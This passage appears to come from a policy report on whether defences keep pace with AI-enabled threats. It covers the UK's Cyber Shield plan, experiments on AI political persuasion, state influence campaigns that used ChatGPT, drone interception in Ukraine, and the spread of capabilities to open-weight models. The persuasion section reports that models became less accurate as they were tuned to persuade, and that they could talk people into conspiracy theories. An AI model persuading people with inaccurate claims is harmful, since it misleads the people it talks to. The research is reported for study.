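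These assessments conflict less than they seem to, because CNAS was describing the past, the National Academies the next few years, and CSET the choices that will shape what follows. The autumn's attacks support the National Academies' near-term view. There is much less evidence for their longer-term hope, which requires the slow, careful work of installing fixes and responding to attacks to become fast, but published figures show installation getting slower. The National Academies also warn that there is no widely accepted way to measure how well AI performs at attack or defence, so the turning point may be hard to recognise.

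### The plan for a Cyber Shield

The British government hopes to speed up that work with Cyber Shield, a planned national network of AI agents. The NCSC would supply the platform and threat information, while security companies and open-source developers would build agents to work inside organisations. Martin reports that the first phase has £60 million and will focus on detecting and blocking attacks. A separate £70 million centre will use AI to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy.

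Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* describes the project's longer-term aims. Some agents would look for weaknesses as an attacker might, and others would contain intrusions and make repairs, within limits set by each organisation, the government or a regulator. One organisation's agents could pass information about a threat to others, and the system could block a malicious web address nationally. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, accepts that the project faces "significant delivery challenges".

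The first phase of the NCSC's work on autonomous defenders fits fairly well with Chismon's reasons for not relying on them yet, because staff can reverse a mistaken block on a web address more easily than a patch that has damaged a database. The agency also plans a research agenda on the problems he describes. Chismon says organisations can't just wait for the agents to arrive.

People in the security industry welcomed the plan but doubted it would reach everyone who needs it. Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio told Computer Weekly that old infrastructure and slow patching would keep many essential organisations from working at machine speed, and that public bodies might struggle with the continuing cost. Kevin Marriott of Immersive asked who would act on all the flaws the agents found. Michael Jepson of CybaVerse pointed out that many organisations' security fails because of weak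 passwords and badly configured systems, which an agent looking for technical flaws might miss.

These companies sell security services, so they have an interest in saying that a government platform cannot solve the problem alone. Even so, the NCSC's own findings about neglected patches and tolerated weaknesses support that claim. Marriott's question is probably the most important, because if the agents mainly find flaws, Cyber Shield will add to a backlog of flaws that organisations are already failing to clear.

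### Who gets protected?

Large software companies and their customers are likely to benefit first. A company like Mozilla can fix its own product and send the update to users, and a bank can pay people to install patches at night. Schools are in a much weaker position. Together with colleges and other educational bodies, they made up 204 of the 395 victims in the PaperCut campaign. GreyNoise attributes this to PaperCut's popularity in education, not to deliberate targeting, so schools can be among the first victims even when attackers haven't singled them out.

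An average can hide uneven patching. Suppose ten large companies have 8,000 computers each and install a patch immediately, while 400 schools have 50 computers each and don't install it. The patch covers 80% of the computers but only about 2% of the organisations. The second figure is more useful to an attacker who wants to interrupt as many local services as possible.

The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result on 1 December with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The agency thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that fall short of its basic standards. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC expects open-weight models to reach comparable abilities during 2027, since they trail the best models by about four to six months. An organisation that takes 87 days to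 install a patch could get faster in that time, but one that first needs a budget to replace its equipment may not.

Old equipment is the hardest case, because its maker may no longer issue patches. Horne blames decades of "doing tech on the cheap", in which organisations kept unsupported systems running to save money. AI that writes patches faster helps these machines only if somebody can install the patches. Otherwise they stay exposed until their owner replaces or isolates them. The NCSC advises owners to take an internet-facing system offline if they can't scan, patch or monitor it, and to assume until then that intruders may already be inside. This is simple enough for a forgotten file server but much harder for an old machine that controls a water company's distant pump, because disconnecting it may mean sending someone to operate the pump by hand.

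## Does AI persuasion outpace detection and correction?

In text conversations, AI models now change people's minds more than expert human persuaders do, and protections such as labels and corrections reach only some of the people exposed. But most of the effect measured in experiments fades within months, and there is little evidence that the covert campaigns uncovered so far changed many minds. There is also no agreement on how much persuasion would amount to a catastrophe.

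### Where would the threshold be?

OpenAI once tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy in the first version of its Preparedness Framework (2023). The highest threshold for persuasion was content that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests.

In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked category. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), presents the change as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. OpenAI also pointed out that its rules already prohibit using its products to manipulate political views. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was no longer even a subject for further research under the framework. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told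 Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

OpenAI's ban on political manipulation restricts what users do regardless of how persuasive the model is, so it does not commit the company to testing the persuasiveness of each new model.

Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, which Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still labels "exploratory". A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm. The framework does not quantify "substantially" or list the contexts.

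Google recommends only moderate security for the weights of such a model, reasoning that the harm would come more slowly than in other fields and that society could defend itself. In effect, this assumes that the protection gap will be short, but the framework cites no measurement of those defences. Google has begun to measure the harm. In a study that Google DeepMind (2026) described in March, researchers randomly assigned people to a comparison group without AI, a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or a model without such instructions, then recorded changes in their attitudes and behaviour.

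### How far can a conversation move people?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation of about nine minutes. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o raised agreement by 11.8 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Talking with an earlier version raised agreement 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written.

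Tailoring arguments to personal data, which many people had feared would make AI persuasive, added only about 0.4 points. Using ten times as much computing in training added about 1.6 points. Extra training aimed at persuasion could do more. It raised a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, making it about as persuasive as a far larger commercial model from August 2024. Small groups may therefore get persuasive models almost as early as states do.

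Elections are a harder test, because people usually know the candidates and have already taken sides. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek et al., 2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. The experiment included 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, and 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles in 2025. According to PsyPost, a conversation of about six minutes moved Americans by nearly four points out of 100, considerably more than a typical video advertisement. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about ten points. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effect might differ in a real campaign.

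In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI-generated content can match human writing in experiments. Later that year, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI was more persuasive. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, paid them to prepare, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

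The same team tested behaviour as well as opinion. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser whose firm had worked for the charity for years. Compared with a conversation on another subject, the fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7p and the model by about 21p.

These effects fade, as follow-up surveys show.

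| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Political issues, Britain, 2025 study | One month | 36% to 42% |
| Presidential election, United States | Several weeks | About a third |
| Political issues, Britain, 2026 study | 5 to 10 months | About 14% |
| Charitable giving, Britain, 2026 study | About 4.5 months | None detectable |

In the 2026 study of political issues, the average shift had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the follow-up, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The remaining shift is small, but it came from a single chat with a stranger. The follow-up did not test the effect of having such a conversation every week.

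### Why were the most persuasive models less accurate?

The 2025 British study also checked 466,769 factual claims the models made. The training methods and instructions that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, probably because both persuasiveness and accuracy depend on how many claims a model makes. Models were most persuasive when instructed to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. Under that instruction, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions.

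David Rand, who worked on both this study and the election experiments, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) that lies are not more compelling than truth. He attributes the falsehoods to models running out of good facts when they have to supply a great many. Suppose there are 20 true and relevant facts in favour of a policy. A model that makes ten claims can take them all from that list, but one that makes 37 can take at most 20, or 54%.

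The 2026 experiments support this account. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over specially coached debaters disappeared. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor judges of accuracy, since the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

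So audiences can't be relied on to filter out false claims. The errors may also be politically uneven, as *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) notes that chatbots in the election experiments were less accurate when they argued for right-wing positions. However, accuracy varied widely between models in 2026, and some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders. The trade-off is a tendency, and developers may be able to reduce it.

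### Detection and labels

Software can recognise AI-written text fairly well if the passage is long enough. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas found that the best detector they tested made almost no errors on medium and long passages. But even a small error rate matters on a large platform. Suppose people write a million comments and AI writes 10,000, and a detector catches 95% of the AI comments while wrongly flagging 1% of the human ones. It flags 9,500 AI comments and 10,000 human ones, so more than half of its flags are wrong.

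Fake images, audio and video have proved harder to detect. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on fakes that had circulated online. Freely available detectors scored 45% to 50% lower on these than on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic specialists. In *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023), ordinary listeners recognised fake voices 73% of the time. Both the fakes and the detectors have changed since these studies, and platforms publish little about how many posts they check.

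Developers can also add a watermark, a hidden pattern that software can recognise later, when a model produces content. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024), Google DeepMind tested one on nearly 20 million answers from its Gemini models without making the answers noticeably worse. By May 2025 Google had marked more than 10 billion pieces of content. Nobody knows what share of all AI content that is, because the total is unknown. Watermarks also help only with models whose developers add them.

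A provenance label is a signed record, attached to a file, of how the file was made. Many large technology companies support a common standard for these records, but viewers benefit only if platforms display them. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with such a record to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, and they had to open the description to see this. However, the test used only one video.

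China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and the European Union's AI Act includes a similar duty. These laws can get honest companies to label their content, but a covert campaign already hides who runs it and is unlikely to comply. Labels may also do little to protect the people who see them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research that found AI messages no less persuasive when readers knew their source, and the voters in the election experiments changed their views despite knowing they were talking to an AI.

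Detection also has a deeper limit, because whether an article's author exists is, in Cunningham's terms, a fact that is not in the text. Many honest people use AI to polish their writing, so finding that AI helped with an article does not show whether its author is real.

### Can AI correct false beliefs?

The same ability to marshal facts can be used to correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to their reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later. A professional fact-checker reviewed 128 of the model's claims and rated 99.2% of them true and none false.

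Boissin and colleagues confirmed the effect in a 2025 experiment with 955 people, and found that it was about as large when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. This suggests that the effect comes from the evidence rather than from greater trust in machines.

But GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it lowered it in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), where it argued either for or against theories that participants were unsure about. A corrective conversation afterwards reversed the increase in belief, and instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theories.

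Correction therefore works well for people who sit down and talk, but the difficulty is reaching enough people. Researchers paid the participants, whereas convinced believers have little reason to seek out a conversation meant to change their minds. People may get corrections when they ask an ordinary chatbot about a rumour, but nobody appears to have measured how many do. A false story can also reach people in a few seconds, while the correction takes several minutes of their attention.

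### What have real campaigns achieved?

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. The Russian one mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its operators appeared to control a research centre there through an invented person, and the centre's local employees apparently did not know who they worked for. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and to script audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials.

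In one case the operators said they had posed as education officials in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. Stories matching this account appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, thinks the schools were tricked. But the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and OpenAI warned against accepting their claims at face value.

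Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) gives OpenAI's ratings on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. The Russian campaign was the first that OpenAI had disrupted at Category 5. But its operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign material. The campaign is therefore rather weak evidence of AI's power to persuade, even though it is the most successful in the company's records.

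AI mattered more to the Iranian campaign. Its operators used ChatGPT to improve articles and write to editors under seven false names, and outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that AI had helped make the writing seem authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. OpenAI rated the articles Category 4, but rated the same operators' AI-written social media comments only Category 2 because few people responded to the comments.

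Other campaigns this year did worse. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) found no evidence that Chinese posts against American data centres had spread meaningfully beyond the operators' own accounts. As CyberScoop points out, OpenAI is not neutral here because it wants to build data centres, though this would give it a reason to exaggerate the campaign rather than play it down. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, describes an elaborate fake institute in Israel that apparently reached small audiences.

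OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years, and Meta reported taking down about 20 such networks in 2024. Nobody can calculate the share of campaigns caught from these counts, because the number that escaped notice is unknown. Takedowns can also be late. The earliest article in the Iranian campaign dates from July 2025, about 15 months before OpenAI announced the bans. A ban also doesn't remove articles that other outlets have already published.

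### Is exposure still the limit?

The record of these campaigns fits the view that people are hard to persuade in large numbers. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign propaganda, but treats its effect on public opinion as an open question. Hackenburg and colleagues add that a message's reach usually varies far more than its persuasiveness.

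Suppose a campaign gets 2% of voters into a conversation and moves each of them by 3.9 points, roughly the American result. The average shift across all voters is 0.08 points. If a third of the effect remains a month later, the average shift is under 0.03 points. This could decide an extremely close election, particularly if the campaign finds undecided voters in the right places, but it is far from control over public opinion.

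The opposing view is that cheap personal dialogue removes the old limit on persuasion, a shortage of skilled people. The researchers paid professional canvassers £140 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation costs about £33 and a million of them would cost about £33 million. If a model could do the same for a hypothetical 10p per conversation, a million would cost £100,000.

However, a million such conversations would also take about 233,000 hours of other people's time, which cheaper computing can't supply. Most people won't reply to a stranger who wants to discuss immigration for a quarter of an hour, so covert operators have to win their attention. The outlets that published the Iranian articles already had readers, which may be why the articles did better than the comments.

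Companies that run popular chatbots don't have this difficulty, because hundreds of millions of people talk with chatbots every week, some of them about politics. If 40% of voters used one chatbot and it left each of them one point closer to some position, the average across all voters would move 0.4 points. That is five times the immediate effect of the campaign above, even though each person moved much less. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that power could flow to the suppliers of persuasive AI, who decide which positions their models promote.

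Exposure still looks like the main limit on covert campaigns, and the evidence from 2026 supports that view fairly well. That evidence is much less reassuring about a government or company that controls a chatbot people already use and trust. The takedowns described above would not help there, because the company responsible for the bans would be doing the persuading.

### Why is this gap hard to date?

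In biology and cybersecurity, researchers can describe the event they fear, such as an infection or a network intrusion, and someone can usually establish when it happened. Persuasion may do its worst harm through many small changes in opinion, which are hard to separate from the effects of news, prices and ordinary politics. If a government loses an election by half a point after a foreign campaign, no one can rerun the election without the campaign to see whether the result changes. Experiments can show when models became able to shift an individual's opinion, which they clearly could by 2025, but that date isn't T_H(a) for a catastrophe.

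T_P(c) is no easier to determine. A patch covers a known number of computers, but nobody has a list of the people who have come across a false claim, and someone who has seen a correction may not believe it or remember it. Many political questions also have no correct belief to restore, and a protection strong enough to stop people from changing their minds would itself be harmful.

Narrower harms, such as fraud with cloned voices, allow specific dates for T_H(a) and T_P(c). T_H(a) could be the month when criminals can cheaply imitate a company director well enough to fool an employee. T_P(c) could be the month when 90% of companies confirm large payments by calling a number they already have on file. An auditor could count the companies that do this.

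## Do drones and robots outpace the defences against them?

Russia began sending jet-powered attack drones in large numbers in summer 2026. Ukraine was stopping about 55% of them in September and about 80% by December. Protection has come more slowly elsewhere. The United States had an interceptor that worked in tests by 2020, but in early 2026 the country and its allies were still rushing to get cheap defences. If drones damage a power grid, repairs can take years.

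Physical threats from AI include robots, armed drones that partly steer themselves, and damage to infrastructure. Drones are the best case to study because observers can count launches, interceptions and hits. But the figures need some caution. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026) warns that much of the information comes from Ukrainian intelligence agencies, which have a stake in the war. Photographs and videos of wreckage support the general picture.

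### What AI does in drones and robots

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no threshold for controlling drones or robots, so a model could become excellent at flying drones without reaching any of the framework's thresholds. Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and Google's for manipulation don't cover this ability either.

Most of the evidence about AI control of drones comes from the battlefield. According to Meduza, Ukraine's interceptor drones carry cameras and small computers that can recognise a target, and automated systems steer them in the last stage of flight. An operator only has to launch the interceptor towards the target, so the work takes less skill and succeeds more often. FPRI's *Better Late Than Never, US and Allies Race toward Ukrainian Counter-Shahed Tech* (2026) describes Merops, an American system that can find and destroy drones by itself once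 they are in range.

It is hard to say how much of Ukraine's success is due to AI, because interception rates also depend on radar, human crews and fighter aircraft. A controlled comparison would give some crews interceptors with automatic steering and similar crews interceptors without it.

Robots are less advanced than drones. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) called the humanoid robots that technology companies were building "rudimentary", though it expected later ones to be far more agile. Schmidt has an interest in the subject, since his company developed the Merops interceptor drone.

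### How long did Ukraine need?

Russia's main long-range drone is the Shahed, an Iranian design that flies to its target and explodes. Ukraine took about three years to learn to stop the propeller-driven version (Vivdych 2026, *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*). Cheap interceptor drones became common at the end of 2025, and by February they accounted for about a third of the drones Ukraine stopped (Kyiv Dialogue, *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XIV*). Ukraine's overall interception rate rose from 80.2% in December to 90% in March (Kossov 2026, *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*).

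Russia responded by fitting its drones with jet engines, which roughly doubled their speed, and many interceptors could not catch them. Russia launched about 350 jet drones in June 2026 and 1,500 in July, and the share of all drones that got through began to rise again (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026), in *A war of drones*).

The length of the protection gap depends on which date counts as the start of the threat. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is firing more missiles and drones than Ukraine can stop* (2026) dates the first use of jet drones to June 2025, a year before they became common.

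| Start of the threat | Until Ukraine stopped 55% | Until it stopped 80% | Until it stopped 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use, June 2025 | 15 months | 18 months | Not yet |
| Large-scale use, July 2026 | 2 months | 5 months | Not yet |

A country can have a high interception rate while some of its towns have no interceptors, so the rate does not fully measure coverage. Even so, the table shows that Ukraine had about a year's warning. Harasym and colleagues blame its political and military leaders for failing to anticipate the change. Ukraine's manufacturers then had to refine new interceptors and mass-produce them during the attacks.

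High interception rates also took time to spread within Ukraine. Some air defence units reported interception rates of around 80% in late October, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026). The commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, gave that figure for the whole country about six weeks later. Euronews adds that restrictions on American satellite services showed how much the defence relies on US technology. Coverage can therefore also shrink if a supplier withdraws.

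These rates are approximate. President Zelensky said in late September that Ukraine had stopped about 55% of 2,730 jet drones that month, or roughly 1,500. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026) puts the number stopped at 1,935 for the month. Zelensky spoke before the month ended, which may explain much of the difference, but the full-month rate could have been well above or below 55%.

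A national average also depends on the mix of drones. In one week in late November, Ukraine shot down 77% of jet drones and neutralised 91% of the others (Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). About 255 jet drones and 70 others got through. Those figures imply that Russia launched roughly 1,100 jet drones and 800 others, and that Ukraine stopped about 83% overall. If Russia had sent only the older kind, the same defences would have stopped about 91%.

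### What does it cost to stop a drone?

Ukraine can stop a jet drone for as little as $2,000 or as much as $4 million, depending on what it uses, according to a charity's figures in Mukhina's *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save* (2026). Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* gives an estimate of $50,000 to $70,000 for an older Shahed. A cheap interceptor therefore costs far less than the drone it destroys, but an interceptor for the American Patriot system costs more than $3 million (CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*).

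If a drone costs *c* and defenders stop a share *q*, the attacker pays an average of c/(1 − q) for each drone that gets through. Meduza reports that jet drones cost several times as much as older drones. The assumed costs in the table are $60,000 for an older drone and three times that for a jet drone.

| Share stopped | Cost per older drone that gets through | Cost per jet drone that gets through |
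|---|---|---|
| 55% | $133,000 | $400,000 |
| 80% | $300,000 | $900,000 |
| 95% | $1.2 million | $3.6 million |

Ukraine stopped about 55% of Russia's jet drones in September. By December it was stopping about 95% of the older drones. If it was already doing so in September, each jet that got through that month cost Russia $400,000, compared with $1.2 million for each older drone that did. This explains why the jets were worth building despite their higher price. By December, the cost per jet that got through had risen to $900,000, still below the $1.2 million for older drones. If Ukraine could stop 95% of the jets too, each one that got through would cost Russia more than an older drone that did.

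Ukraine's costs depend on how well its cheap interceptors work. If interceptors costing $2,000 each destroy 90% of the drones shot down and missiles costing $1 million each destroy the rest, the average cost per drone destroyed is about $102,000, nearly all of it for missiles. If the interceptors' share falls to 60%, the average rises to about $401,000. Drapatyi said that F-16 fighters were shooting down 40% of the jet drones and that missiles for the F-16s were in short supply (Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

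Comparing the prices of a drone and an interceptor leaves out the value of what the interceptor protects. A $1 million missile is well worth its price if it saves a power station. Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor* adds that air defence keeps enemy aircraft away altogether, which a count of drones shot down doesn't measure. These are good reasons to keep expensive missiles, but they don't solve the problem of running out.

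### Do larger swarms help the attacker?

The model that Garfinkel and Dafoe apply to missile defence gives the expected number of hits as

E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Here A is the number of attacking missiles, D the number of interceptors, P the chance that an interceptor hits its target, and Q the chance that a surviving missile hits its target. If both sides double their numbers, D/A stays the same, so the number of hits doubles, as in the earlier example of the ship.

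Drones used for defence might eventually escape this pattern because, unlike missiles, they can hover and take on several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected growing swarms to help attackers at first, and to help defenders later only if defenders could fill the airspace around a target with drones. They noted that their argument would matter less if defenders relied mainly on guns or other weapons instead of drones.

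Ukraine's experience in the first half of 2026 looked rather like the later phase, in which defenders gain. CSIS's *The New Salvo War* reports that the average Russian wave grew from about 100 drones and missiles in 2022 to nearly 300 in 2025. If Ukraine had kept intercepting the same share, nearly three times as many would have got through. But on four nights in February, when Russia launched around 400 drones a night, Ukraine intercepted at least 89% each time. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation reports rates of 93% to 96% in large attacks in June and early July. The number of drones that got through fell from 634 in May to 571 in June, continuing a decline that began the previous autumn.

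This is only weak evidence that defenders had filled the sky. Russia launched fewer drones after May, which would reduce the number getting through even if the defence stayed the same. Ukraine's interceptors typically carry explosives and are probably destroyed when they hit. If so, they behave more like missiles than like the defenders Garfinkel and Dafoe had in mind, which could take on one attacker after another. Better interceptors and better-trained crews are a simpler explanation, because they raise P.

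Russia then introduced jet drones, which changed how much success each side could expect from a given investment. Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish this kind of change from adding more weapons to an existing kind of conflict. A defence can therefore improve as both sides invest more and still lose ground when the attacker introduces a new type of drone.

Short-range drones at the front might be a better test, because there are so many of them. Ukraine brought down 24,000 small Russian copter drones in August, or one a day for every 1.5 kilometres of front (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine downed a record 24,000 Russian copter drones in August*). That figure can't show whether defenders were stopping a rising share without the number Russia launched.

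### Bases, airports, power stations and crowds

Other armed forces had a long time to prepare. The American Coyote interceptor was regularly hitting its targets in tests by 2020, but the United States did not deploy it widely (RUSI's *A Decade-Long Struggle to Thwart Iran's Drones Carries Warnings for the UK*). In 2023 it shot down several drones during an attack in Syria, but one got through and injured allied fighters. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, a Shahed struck the US Navy's headquarters in Bahrain in daylight. FPRI reports that at about that time, fewer than 10% of the Shaheds Russia launched at Ukraine were hitting their targets, and says the United States and its Gulf allies had been slow to adopt Ukraine's methods.

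Russia also has too many widely spread targets to defend them all, although the places it has chosen to protect are hard to hit. About 10% of Ukraine's attacking drones reach their targets, according to RUSI research reported in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*.

Civilian sites make this problem much larger. Suppose a country has 2,000 airports, power stations, stadiums and similar places, and enough crews to protect 200 of them. If each crew stops 90% of the drones sent at its site, and attackers choose sites at random, the country stops only 9% of the drones. Ukraine gets much better results because it has built a national network of sensors and interceptors during a long war, and because its people accept the use of guns and fighter jets over their towns.

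Many of those methods would be hard to use in a country at peace. Intercepted drones can also cause damage when they fall. In March 2026, debris from one interception started a fire in an oil industry zone in the United Arab Emirates. Debris may do no harm in the open ground around a power station, and an airport can protect passengers by suspending flights, though this causes disruption. But falling debris could kill people in a crowd, so a defence that works well on a battlefield may not be acceptable there.

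### How long do repairs take?

Drones can still damage a power grid when defences stop most of them. In June, Russian drones hit 485 sites in Ukraine, even though fewer drones got through than in May. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation reports that Ukraine has lost 70% of its electricity-generation capacity since 2022, though that figure may include power stations under Russian occupation as well as damaged ones.

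Electricity grids rely on large transformers to change the voltage so that power can travel long distances and then enter homes. Hendrycks and colleagues note that these transformers "can take years to replace". A two-year wait would be more than eight times as long as the 87 days that Moody's found organisations typically take to patch a software flaw that attackers are known to exploit. A patch also costs almost nothing to copy, whereas workers have to build, transport and connect every transformer. They also have to build walls and other protection for equipment separately at each site.

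Spare transformers shorten an outage only while they last. For example, a grid operator might have ten spares that each take two weeks to install, and face a two-year wait for new ones. With enough crews, the operator could replace eight failed transformers within weeks, but if 30 failed, 20 would stay out of service for about two years. Another 20 spares would cover the shortfall, but the operator would have to order them two years before the failures.

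This makes it risky to wait for proof of a new threat. Suppose AI gives a few states a new way to damage grids, and other attackers get the same capability six months later. A grid operator orders spares on the day the capability first appears, and delivery takes 24 months. The spares then arrive 18 months after the other attackers get the capability. But a spare transformer is useful whether a drone, a storm or a cyberattack caused the damage, so an operator can justify buying one without predicting what AI will be able to do.

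### Could drones cause a catastrophe?

Drones already cause great suffering, but even very large attacks have directly killed far fewer people than a pandemic can. One Russian attack with more than 800 drones and missiles killed at least four civilians, according to CSIS's *Russia's Massed Strikes*. At that rate, killing 100,000 people would take about 20 million weapons, or two centuries of launches at 8,000 a month. This estimate is rough because it rests on a single attack on a well-defended country whose people use shelters, and other attacks have been much deadlier. The United Nations counted 95% more civilian deaths in Ukraine in October 2026 than a year earlier, though ballistic missiles, few of which Ukraine can stop, contributed to the increase.

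Damage to infrastructure could kill more people indirectly, for instance by leaving a region without heating in winter. But Ukraine has kept functioning through more than four years of war and the loss of most of its generating capacity, though a country with less time to adapt might do worse.

Hendrycks and colleagues list next-generation drones among possible "superweapons" that could give one state sweeping advantages while leaving its rivals' nuclear deterrents intact. They don't estimate how many drones this would take. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that the military analyst Paul Scharre has suggested swarms might one day contain billions of drones.

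For now, manufacturing is the main limit on such plans. Russia took about two and a half years to go from experimental jet drones to producing 3,000 a month (UNITED24 Media, *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000*). Such factories are hard to hide. Satellite images have shown new launch sites for Russian drones, and Zelensky said in September that internal documents showed Russia planning to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027 (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*). Small groups can obtain some drones but have no comparable factories, so they are much less likely to cause a catastrophe with drones than with a pathogen, which multiplies by itself.

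Defenders face the same limit, since they also have to build interceptors, sensors and spare equipment. Watching an enemy's factories gives them some warning, but this helps only if they start building in time. Ukraine largely failed to do so in the year after the first jet drones appeared. Better robots could shorten that warning by speeding up production. At 3,000 drones a month, a factory network would need about 28 years to make a million. If automation raised output a hundredfold, the network would need just over three months, and a defender who had not already built similar factories would have very little time to respond.

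## How long does a head start for defenders last?

Most estimates from 2026 suggest that in cybersecurity, the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, are four to seven months ahead of the best models that anyone can download. Defenders with early access have used that time to find serious flaws much faster than anyone could fix them. Whether the lead is long enough depends mainly on how quickly customers install patches. The length of the lead in biology is less certain.

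### Why the biggest spenders usually come first

A head start is the period in which defenders can use a capability that most attackers cannot. It can exist because new AI capabilities usually appear first in models that cost a great deal to train. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain what happens next. They write the performance *p* that a developer gets from an investment *i* as

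p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h converts dollars into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Both improve over time as chips get cheaper and algorithms get more efficient.

This has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys better performance, so the leaders advance too. Suppose a model can carry out some dangerous task once its performance passes a certain level. A large developer reaches that level first, then a medium-sized company, and eventually an individual. By then the large developer is well past it and may have found other dangerous capabilities.

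Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that computing power per dollar doubled about every two years, and that the computing that image-recognition algorithms needed halved every nine months. Together, these trends would halve the cost of a given result about every six and a half months. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell at about that rate, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. At that pace, repeating a $100 million training run would still cost about $1 million after three and a half years.

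Small groups are only months behind because they don't have to pay to train a model themselves. A company with a large budget can train one and publish its weights. Running the model still takes hardware, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year.

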